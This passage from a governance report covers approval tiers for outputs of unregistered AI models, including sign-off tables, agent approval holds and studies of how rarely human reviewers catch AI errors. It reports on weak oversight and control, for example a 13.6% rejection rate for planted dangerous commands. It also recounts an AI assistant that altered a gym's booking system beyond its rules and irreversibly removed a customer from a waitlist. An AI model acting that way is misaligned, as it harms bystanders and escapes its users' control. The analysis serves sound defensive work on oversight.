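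Money is also a bad measure of harm to people's rights. Suppose a wrongly refused benefit claim would deprive someone of £300. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, each review prevents an average loss of £9, so the benefits office would almost never pay for one. It would mostly review large claims, although the people with small claims may need the money most. The office also doesn't bear the loss from a wrong refusal. Under the Canadian rules, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and no department can avoid this by showing that the reviews cost more than they save.

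The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, also matches oversight of automated decisions to risk. It recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

Approval rules can reasonably give some weight to reviewers' limited time, because an office that sends every decision to a senior official will pay people late, which also harms them. A workable compromise is to let rights and reversibility set the minimum level of approval and use the formula only to decide whether to require more. An office could also let favourable decisions through faster than refusals, since wrongly paying a claimant £300 harms them less than wrongly refusing it.

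### Ways around the tiers

#### Teams score themselves

The team that fills in the questionnaire usually wants to launch the system, and a few optimistic answers can lower the system's approval level. As its main protection, Canada requires outside reviewers to first check the answers and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they are supposed to stop the review until the department has dealt with them. The guide recommends choosing reviewers from outside the department and says they must disclose any conflict of interest.

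This works less well at the lowest level, because peer review starts at Level II, so a team that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the reviewers who would have noticed the mistake. Outsiders can object to the published assessment, but only if they read it. A private company could have an auditor rescore a random sample of its lowest-tier uses. If 10% of those uses were in the wrong tier, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified use.

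There is no time for any of this with a single output, so it helps to base tiers on facts that are hard to dispute. Criteria such as "refuses a benefit" and "pays more than £100" leave less room for optimistic judgement than "has a moderate impact". The person who wants to use the output shouldn't choose its tier alone.

#### Tasks can be split

A clerk with a £100 limit can get around it by splitting a £450 refund into five payments of £90. Decisions can be split in a similar way. For example, one model removes weak job applications, another summarises the rest, and a third suggests interview questions. Each team can say that its model only assists, but together the models may largely decide who gets the job.

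The Canadian directive deals with this by covering any system that makes even one of the decisions leading to the final one. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks is easier to exploit, although the rule on profiling would apply to many systems that evaluate job applicants. An organisation can adopt the Canadian approach by setting the tier from the final effect on the person and adding up all payments to the same customer over, say, a month. This will sometimes put a harmless step in a high tier. A program that only converts applications to PDF doesn't need the same approval as one that rejects them, so the organisation should allow exceptions for steps that can't change the result.

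#### Small actions add up

Suppose an unregistered model writes 40,000 letters a year, 5% of them contain an error, and each error costs £10. Reviewing one letter is worth only 30 pence, so a sensible manager wouldn't pay for it, and each letter would be in the lowest tier. But together the errors cost £20,000 a year, so a £5,000 test of the model could easily be worth the money. Nobody would order that test if they considered the letters one at a time.

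In SR 26-2, the bank regulators recommend assessing risk both for each model and in aggregate, including where several models share the same data, assumptions or methods. If twelve teams use the same unregistered model, one fault can affect all of them on the same day. The Canadian government suggests more frequent reviews of systems with high volumes or many clients. Its questionnaire also asks what proportion of clients a system will affect. The proportion can mislead, because a tool used on 10% of eight million clients falls in the smallest band even though it affects 800,000 people.

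The simplest remedy is a monthly cap on the number and total value of actions that staff can take with one unregistered model. When they reach the cap, they have to stop until somebody registers the model. This prevents a hundred harmless-looking approvals from turning into a permanent system that nobody has tested. The cap is crude, and it only works if staff record which model they used.

### One tier up, or only for what is unknown

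None of the four policies specifies how much a missing registration should raise the approval level for a single output. There are two obvious options, and what follows is inferred from the policies and the arithmetic above.

An organisation could raise every output of an unregistered model by one approval tier. Staff can learn the rule in a minute, it requires no knowledge of AI, and it gives them a reason to register the models they like. But it treats a model that was refused registration the same as an approved one that the provider updated last night. It also has no effect on outputs already in the top tier. And if the extra approval takes a week, some staff will stop mentioning that they used AI.

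The alternative is to identify what the approver would have learned from the missing registry entry, and raise the approval tier only if that information isn't available elsewhere.

| What is missing | What could fill the gap | If nothing does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The error rate for this use | A test on closed cases, or a full check of this output | Raise the tier |
| The behaviour of a new version | A retest against the old version | Raise the tier |
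| The identity of the model | Logs or the original conversation | Treat the error rate as unknown and raise the tier |
| The provider's terms for handling data | The contract or published terms | Report it separately, because checking the output can't undo a leak |
| Nothing, because reviewers refused the model | New evidence, sent to the people who refused it | Don't use the output |

Using the higher tier only for outputs that staff can't readily check themselves saves a lot of work when they can check many of them. Suppose an organisation gets 1,000 outputs a month from unregistered models, a harmful error costs £10,000, and the higher tier adds an £80 review that catches 60% of these errors. For 700 of the outputs, such as short programs with good tests, only 0.1% still contain a harmful error after staff check them. For the other 300, the rate is 5%. Reviewing all 1,000 costs £80,000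 and prevents expected losses of £94,200, for a net gain of £14,200. Reviewing only the 300 costs £24,000 and prevents expected losses of £90,000, for a net gain of £66,000.

That assumes staff can tell the two groups apart. If they wrongly exempted half of the 300, the gain would fall to £33,000, still more than twice the gain from reviewing everything. But the figures are invented and leave out irreversible harm and people's rights, where a wrong exemption could matter far more than the money saved.

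The main danger of the targeted rule is that the person who judges what is unknown often wants the output approved. Combining the two options reduces this danger. Every unregistered output starts one tier higher and moves down only when someone shows evidence that fills the gap, such as a test file or a retest. A user's assurance that the model has worked well for months doesn't count. Outputs from a refused model can't move down this way, and no one can use a top-tier output to decide a case until the model has a valid entry.

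## Who signs, and what they must check first

Once an organisation has set the tier, someone still has to stop the action, gather the evidence and answer for the decision. The procedure below adapts the checks in ClinGuard, the layer of fixed rules for hospital care mentioned earlier, for a human approver. Wu and colleagues say the layer checks whether the AI assistant has permission, whether each claim points to a source, whether policy allows the action, whether anything is missing, and who is responsible.

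1. Hold the action. The user saves the output unchanged and keeps it out of any system that would send, pay or publish it. The hold shouldn't harm anyone, so an office that is considering whether to stop a benefit should keep paying it in the meantime.
2. Identify the model. The user hands over the original conversation or the log, and the approver looks for an entry that covers the model, its version and this use. If nobody can find out which model it was, the approver writes "model unknown".
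3. Assign the tier. The approver applies the organisation's written criteria.
4. Gather the evidence. The user supplies the question and the documents they gave the model, and notes where the approver can confirm each important fact.
5. Decide. The approver chooses one of the four decisions below.
6. Record. The approver saves the output, the evidence, the decision and the reason for it.

The Government of Canada expects peer reviewers' reports to include the date, the model version, and the reviewers' names and affiliations, which is a good minimum for step 6. Wu and colleagues also include the alternatives considered. They tie each approval to hashes of the proposed action and of the information behind it, so the approval no longer applies if either changes. An office without such software can instead make it a rule that an approval covers only the saved text and that any later edit needs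 another review.

### Four possible decisions

The approver can let the organisation act on the output, with corrections if necessary. This makes sense when someone has checked everything that matters.

Another option is to repeat the work with a registered model and compare the results. If that model is approved for this use, the organisation can act on its output under the usual conditions and discard the original. The comparison is still useful because it shows the approver where the outputs disagree and need checking. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may make the same mistakes, for example if they learned from similar data. Suppose two models each get 5% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If they are both wrong in 3% of cases, an agreed answer is wrong about 3.1% of the time.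 Staff should also keep the result of every run, or someone could repeat the question until the registered model gives the answer they want.

The approver can instead allow staff to use the output only as a lead. If a model's output includes a claim that a supplier has lost its licence, a clerk looks up the licence in the public register, and the decision is then based on the register. This works well for specific claims but badly for summaries, because checking what a summary contains doesn't show what it left out.

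Finally, the approver can refuse. Wu and colleagues make it a fixed rule that unresolved uncertainty can't lead to approval. Unregistered models need the same rule, because an undecided approver with a deadline may otherwise sign. Other approvers should be able to see the refusal, so that the user can't quietly ask someone else.

### What an approver needs

SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies, uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. The agencies wrote this about models, so applying it to individual outputs is an inference. But the conditions apply easily to outputs too, because they describe the reviewer.

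The EU's AI Act has a similar list for high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP observes that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. An ordinary chatbot that a recruiter has started using to rank applicants probably came with no such help for that task, which makes the approver's job harder.

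Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both, along with other high-risk duties. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when those duties start. Employers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

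To approve a single output, knowing the subject usually matters more than knowing the model, because there are no test results for the approver to interpret. A course in AI wouldn't qualify someone to judge a disability claim. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital media and communications, gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to review the code. Canada's guide asks for technical and ethical expertise, and strongly recommends several experts because one person rarely has both.

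The Canadian guide is the most specific of these sources on independence. It lists earlier work on the system, a personal or professional relationship, and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest. It also warns about departments that review each other's projects, since each has a reason to be lenient. The equivalent in an office would be two managers who sign each other's outputs. The approver also shouldn't have a target that depends on the output, such as the number of cases closed this week. A small team with nobody who is both independent and competent should borrow an approver from another team, because an independent person who doesn't understand the output can't challenge it.

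Neither the Federal Reserve's conditions nor Article 26's list mentions time for review, though "support" could include it. An approver with two hours to check 40 letters has three minutes for each. If checking a letter properly takes 15 minutes, the organisation has to send each approver fewer letters or accept that most of the signatures give little assurance.

An approver has authority if their refusal stands unless someone more senior overrides it. In Canada, a department that rejects a peer reviewer's recommendation gives its reasons, and an organisation could require the same from anyone who overrides an approver. The approver's authority also has limits. IMDA advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have. Applied to model outputs, this would mean that a clerk who isn't allowed to pay a £5,000 refund can't approve a model's proposal to pay one.

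#### When two people must confirm

The AI Act comes closest to requiring approval of outputs in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people must verify a match before the organisation acts on it. Article 14 requires them to do so separately, but EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

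If two people each catch 60% of false matches and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If the second person trusts the first instead of checking, they still catch only 60%. An organisation that asks for two signatures should therefore hide the first verdict until the second person has decided.

### A proposed sign-off table

Some organisations already match the approver to the possible harm. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes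 a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA's account gives no error rates.

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the Australian publication of that guidance, recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. It also recommends denying access to any agent that isn't in a trusted registry. That registry lists agents and their permitted roles, not models and their tested uses.

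The table below is a proposal that draws on these sources and on the previous section's rule that an output from an unregistered model starts one tier higher until someone supplies the missing evidence. The process owner is the manager responsible for the work, such as the head of complaints.

| Possible harm | Someone has filled the gap, for example by checking the whole output | Model known, but not how often it is wrong | Model unknown |
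| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The user checks and records | The process owner signs after confirming the important facts from sources | The process owner signs after confirming the important facts from sources |
| Moderate | The process owner signs after confirming the important facts from sources | An independent expert and an accountable executive sign, after someone verifies the provenance | No action, because nobody can verify the provenance |
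| High | An independent expert and an accountable executive sign, after someone verifies the provenance | No action until the model has a valid entry or a formal exception | No action until someone identifies the model and it has a valid entry or a formal exception |
| Very high | No action until the model has a valid entry or a formal exception | No action until the model has a valid entry or a formal exception | No action until someone identifies the model and it has a valid entry or a formal exception |

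"No action" applies only to the output, so staff can still do the work without it or use it as a lead. If reviewers have refused the model, nobody acts on its output at any level. For many moderate outputs, getting two senior signatures will take more effort than redoing the work, and the organisation should then redo it.

The sources support parts of each sign-off, but none of them supports a whole cell.

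| Sign-off | Closest published support | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user checks and records | IMDA describes staff at PwC Singapore who review and approve AI-written drafts before relying on them | That this is enough for an unregistered model, since PwC's own teams built and monitor the application its staff use |
| The process owner signs | At Dayos, an engineer approves fixes of moderate severity; the Federal Reserve suggests supplementing a model's output with other information | The choice of the process owner as the signer |
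| An expert and an executive sign | The Government of Canada has outside experts review a system and an assistant deputy minister consider their report before launch | Two signatures on a single output, and the provenance check before them |
| No action | The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying access to unlisted agents; Dayos keeps its agent away from the riskiest requests | Extending this from agents to models and their outputs |

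The stricter sign-offs in the two right-hand columns of the first table are also inferred. The expert judges whether the output is right, and the executive decides whether the organisation should accept the remaining risk, so their signatures don't provide the double check that the EU requires for biometric matches.

### A marketing draft and a benefit refusal

A marketer uses her personal chatbot account to draft a web page for a vacuum cleaner. She saves the conversation and keeps the draft out of the publishing system. The possible harm is low, and she can check all of the text herself. The battery life is 60 minutes in the draft but 45 in the product sheet, so she corrects the draft. She deletes "the quietest in its class" because she can't find a source for it, and publishes the page. One line in a shared log, with the date, the model's name and a link to the conversation, is enough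 of a record.

If the page also promised refunds or made a health claim, the possible harm would be greater, so the process owner would have to sign. If she had pasted next year's unannounced prices into the chatbot, she would also have to report a possible leak.

The benefit case is harder. An officer has to decide from a 60-page file whether to refuse a disability benefit. According to a summary by an unlisted model, the claimant missed two medical assessments. The officer could confirm both dates in ten minutes and still make the wrong decision, because both absences are explained in a hospital letter on page 41 that the summary omits.

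In this case, the possible harm is high and nobody knows how often the model leaves things out, so the office can't act on the summary under the table's rules. Ideally, a colleague who hasn't seen the summary reads the whole file and decides. This takes two hours at two minutes a page, so the summary saves no time. A registered model would help only if its register entry covered benefit files and its tests had included a count of omissions.

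The claimant must also be able to challenge a refusal. According to the Canadian guide for peer reviewers, departments must give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they made a decision, and a way to contest the denial of a benefit. An officer who had relied on the summary could explain a refusal only by repeating it. The guide covers systems that make or support such decisions but doesn't address this situation, so the rest of the answer is inferred.

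### Approving what an agent does

An agent may take dozens of actions between a request and a result, and a review at the end would come too late for some of them. The agent should therefore need human approval before it uses any tool that would change something. In ClinGuard, the AI assistant can propose an action but has no permission to carry it out, and high-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to written instructions, because an agent can ignore instructions.

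The automatic part of such a hold takes little time. In Wu and colleagues' tests with stored and synthetic patient records, the checks took about a tenth of a second, less than 1% of each transaction's time. They caught 91% of deliberately introduced faults in the synthetic records and 87% in the real ones. But no transaction reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests don't show whether the system would let sound actions through.

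Human approval is slow, so organisations have to choose which actions need it. IMDA suggests requiring it for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. The six agencies' examples include system resets and the deletion of critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive. TechInformed reports that the agencies also want a person to give approval before any logs are deleted, and these logs may be the only evidence of which model the agent called.

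An organisation can also block calls to unregistered models by routing all model calls through a gateway that accepts only registered ones. A call to an unlisted model then fails before there is any output to approve. This extends the agencies' advice on unlisted agents to models. IMDA similarly recommends that software block an agent's action by default if no approval policy covers it or the human supervisor is unreachable.

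#### What the approver sees

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. It describes how CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, the agent tells the user where it will save the copy and that it won't modify the original.

Such an explanation can be wrong, particularly if the same model chose the command and wrote the explanation. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The approver should therefore see the exact command or change beside the explanation, along with the models the agent called, whether each is registered, and which effects can't be undone. IMDA also suggests showing a confidence score. For an unregistered model, this could do more harm than good, because nobody has checked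 whether the model is right 90% of the time when its score is 90%.

#### Approving a plan or each step

Someone who approves a plan approves a description of actions the agent hasn't taken yet. The approver can see the overall aim, and IMDA notes that letting them edit the plan may be more productive than offering only yes or no. But the agent may later choose steps that weren't in the plan.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that a user's AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user had asked for the result but hadn't approved the method. After the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. An approval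 request that read "Remove another customer from the waiting list?" would probably have prevented the removal.

An approver who has to review every step may stop reading. If an agent takes 40 steps and each takes 30 seconds to review, the approvals take 20 minutes. The approver may also miss a harmful sequence because each step looks harmless, for example when an agent opens a customer list, compresses it and uploads the file.

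By default, Tencent's CodeBuddy can read files without approval, and permission to edit them lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can be permanent within a project, though CodeBuddy asks for approval again if a later version of the command looks suspicious. Because permanent permission is tied to the command, it could still apply after someone switches the agent to an unregistered model that nobody has tested, so permissions should expire when the model changes.

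Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has the human resources director set limits for its payroll agent before each monthly run instead of approving each step. The limits cover which employee records the agent can use, the caps on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Secure hardware then compares every action with these limits and blocks anything outside them. This suits payroll because the limits are mostly numbers and lists. The limits would stop an unlisted model from paying out too much in total, but not from swapping two employees' salaries.

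#### A code change with an unlisted model behind it

Suppose a programming agent running on a registered model has to fix a fault in a bank's refund software. It passes part of the job to an unregistered model, then proposes a change of 140 lines, 60 of which were written by the unregistered model, according to the log. The hold applies at the merge, where new code joins the product, and only an engineer's account can complete the merge.

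The software pays refunds to every customer, so a mistake could do a lot of harm. Repeating the work is probably the easiest option. The bank blocks the unlisted model, has the agent write the 60 lines again with the registered one, and runs both versions through the tests that existed before the change. New tests by the unlisted model are poor evidence because they may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. If the registered model's version passes, an engineer reviews it like any other change.

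If only the unlisted model can fix the fault, a senior engineer from another team has to read and test all 140 lines, and an executive responsible for payments also has to sign. The engineer should look up every package that the change adds. Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which a language model invents the name of a package and a criminal then publishes malicious code under that name. The approval should also include a hash of the exact code, so that any line the agent adds afterwards stops the merge until the engineer has read it.

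## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

The sign-off table in the previous section only works if reviewers notice when an output is wrong. The earlier calculation of a review's value assumed that they catch 60% of harmful errors, but that figure was invented, and most of the experiments below found lower rates. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. Aviation researchers described it first, and much of the newer evidence involves doctors.

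### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI, not the performance of a real one.

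*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got unaltered advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training of this kind doesn't fully protect physicians from erroneous advice.

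The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. This 14-point gap probably understates the effect of a wrong AI answer, because only three of the second group's six cases contained a planted error. If the whole gap came from those three cases, the second group got about 62% of them right. Some of these physicians may never have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

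Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice, so each gap partly reflects how much right advice helped the doctors. But wrong advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below their baseline after wrong AI advice.

Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors got a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the appointment. A statistical test could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors who didn't get one. This is decent evidence that they didn't simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

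### Reviewers also reject right answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also calculate from the published counts how the physicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

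| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | Physician right afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 644 | 473 | 577 |
| AI wrong | 92 | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 736 | 521 | 608 |

When the AI was wrong, the physicians gave the right final answer 34% of the time (31 of 92), down from 52% before they saw its advice. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right. Overall, the physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but their final answers were right in 608 decisions, compared with 644 for the AI alone.

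Whether human approval reduces harm depends partly on how accurate the model is. If reviewers correct 34% of the model's wrong answers and change 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, review improves accuracy only when the model is wrong more than about 24% of the time (0.24 × 0.34 ≈ 0.76 × 0.10). This threshold comes from one study of exam-style questions and treats all mistakes as equally bad. It would be lower for reviewers who can only hold an output and ask for more evidence, because they can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. An organisation can't apply such a threshold to an unregistered model without first measuring the model's error rate.

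Other studies have found that adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who didn't. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the group without it. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Newer models haven't clearly changed this. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but were not shown to do better than the AI alone.

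### Programmers who review AI-written code

Programmers usually propose changes in a pull request, which colleagues can read before the changes are merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Partway through, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

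Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests without a written human comment therefore roughly quadrupled (0.79 × 3.1 / 0.61 ≈ 4). The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have approved most of the extra work without comment.

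This doesn't show that more bad code got through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer may also approve a short, sound change without comment after reading it closely.

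Reviewers at this company didn't neglect AI-written code more than other code. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that similarly found people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

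*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those that did was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it.

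These four studies are good evidence of how much review takes place, but none of them measured how many planted bugs reviewers found. They therefore can't provide the catch rate an organisation needs to decide how much to rely on a reviewer's approval.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The programming assistant Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026), citing Anthropic, reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve reflexively, though it also says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

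Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97% of the total. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the dangerous requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and how many dangerous and harmless ones each reviewer rejected. The time spent on each request is a useful hint, but a skilled reviewer can recognise a safe command in a second.

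Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. People probably read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured detection. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

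The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer with access to a company's payment system. On the other hand, the command was clearly dangerous, and a subtle fault would be harder to spot. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could also be because testers who click quickly from the start are more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The article doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, 13.6% is so low that it would be unwise to treat a developer's click as a serious safety check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

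### What a second signature adds

If one reviewer misses 30 of 100 errors and a second reviewer independently misses 30% of those, 9 errors get past both. But the errors the first reviewer missed are usually harder to catch than average. If the second reviewer misses 70% of them, 21 get past both, and the second reviewer catches 9 more errors instead of 21 for the same amount of work.

| | Second reviewer's misses are independent | Second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed |
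| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in the outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the first reviewer | 30 | 30 |
| Missed by both | 9 | 21 |
| Extra errors stopped by the second signature | 21 | 9 |

The dermatology study shows that this overlap can arise even when the physicians and the AI don't influence each other. Before they saw the AI's answer, physicians were wrong in 27% of the decisions where the AI was right and 48% of those where it was wrong, because the same questions were hard for both. An organisation that applied the physicians' average error rate of 29% to the AI's mistakes would therefore overestimate how many of those mistakes they could catch.

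Anthropic's experiment allows the same calculation for a person and a program that judged the same 1,053 commands.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They both missed 110, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. The human check still adds almost nothing to the classifier, because the testers caught so few commands. They stopped 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, which would raise the total caught from 937 to 943. Adding the classifier to the human check would raise the total from 143 to 943.

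Adding a second reviewer can also make the first less careful if each relies on the other to catch errors. Two independent reviewers who each miss 55% of errors would together miss about 30% (0.55² ≈ 0.30), the same as one careful reviewer who misses 30% alone. If both missed more than 55%, the two reviews would catch fewer errors than the one careful review did.

The second reviewer should therefore start from different material than the first. In the earlier benefit case, the model's summary left out a hospital letter on page 41 of the file. Having more people read the summary would not have revealed the letter, but a reviewer with the full file would have had a good chance of finding it.

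### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Its author, Ben Green, studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, allowing a flawed system on the condition that a person supervises it can make the system look acceptable without making it safe, and an agency might adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

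The rule can also shift blame onto approvers for errors they had little chance of catching. The approver in the previous section, for example, has three minutes for letters that need 15. When a wrong refusal goes out, the file contains the approver's signature but not the name of the manager who set the workload or the person who chose the model.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives a more extreme example of oversight that came too late. In 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in the United States. The car had driven itself for nearly 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

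Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. For an unregistered model, the organisation would need evidence that its reviewers catch the relevant errors before it could substitute their approval for testing.

Several replies accept much of his evidence but still see a role for human reviewers. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that human oversight is still a necessary safeguard, although current rules make doubtful assumptions about people's judgement and institutions' responsibility. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues for designing institutions to allow for this. *Automation bias in the AI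 Act* attributes part of the problem to the system's design and the setting where people use it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and the article argues that this focus on providers neglects both causes. If poor design and heavy workloads cause some of the failures, an organisation can reduce those failures without giving up human review.

Green's argument works better against organisations that collect signatures without checking whether review catches errors than against human review in general. A reviewer who catches a third of wrong answers may still prevent serious harm, particularly if the alternative is no check. Someone also has to hear the claimant's objection and have the power to change the decision. But the evidence above supports his demand that organisations test oversight before relying on it. They can also avoid some of the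 unfair blame on reviewers by recording, beside each signature, the reviewer's time and workload and the name of the manager who set them.

### Which remedies have evidence

The best-tested remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six cases again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on the average of scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The two parts of the remedy were tested together, so their separate effects are unknown, and the true benefit could be quite small.

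An organisation could only partly copy this for an unregistered model. It has no accuracy figure for the model on the task, and if the model is unknown, it probably can't give the approver even a general benchmark score. But registered models could rate the output, and the approver could look more closely if the rating is low. The approver should still check outputs with high ratings, because the registered models may make the same mistake as the unregistered one.

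#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Green considers it promising to have people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though he also discusses its limits. The clearest benefit is a record of their initial answers. Without that record, nobody would know that physicians in the dermatology study had changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

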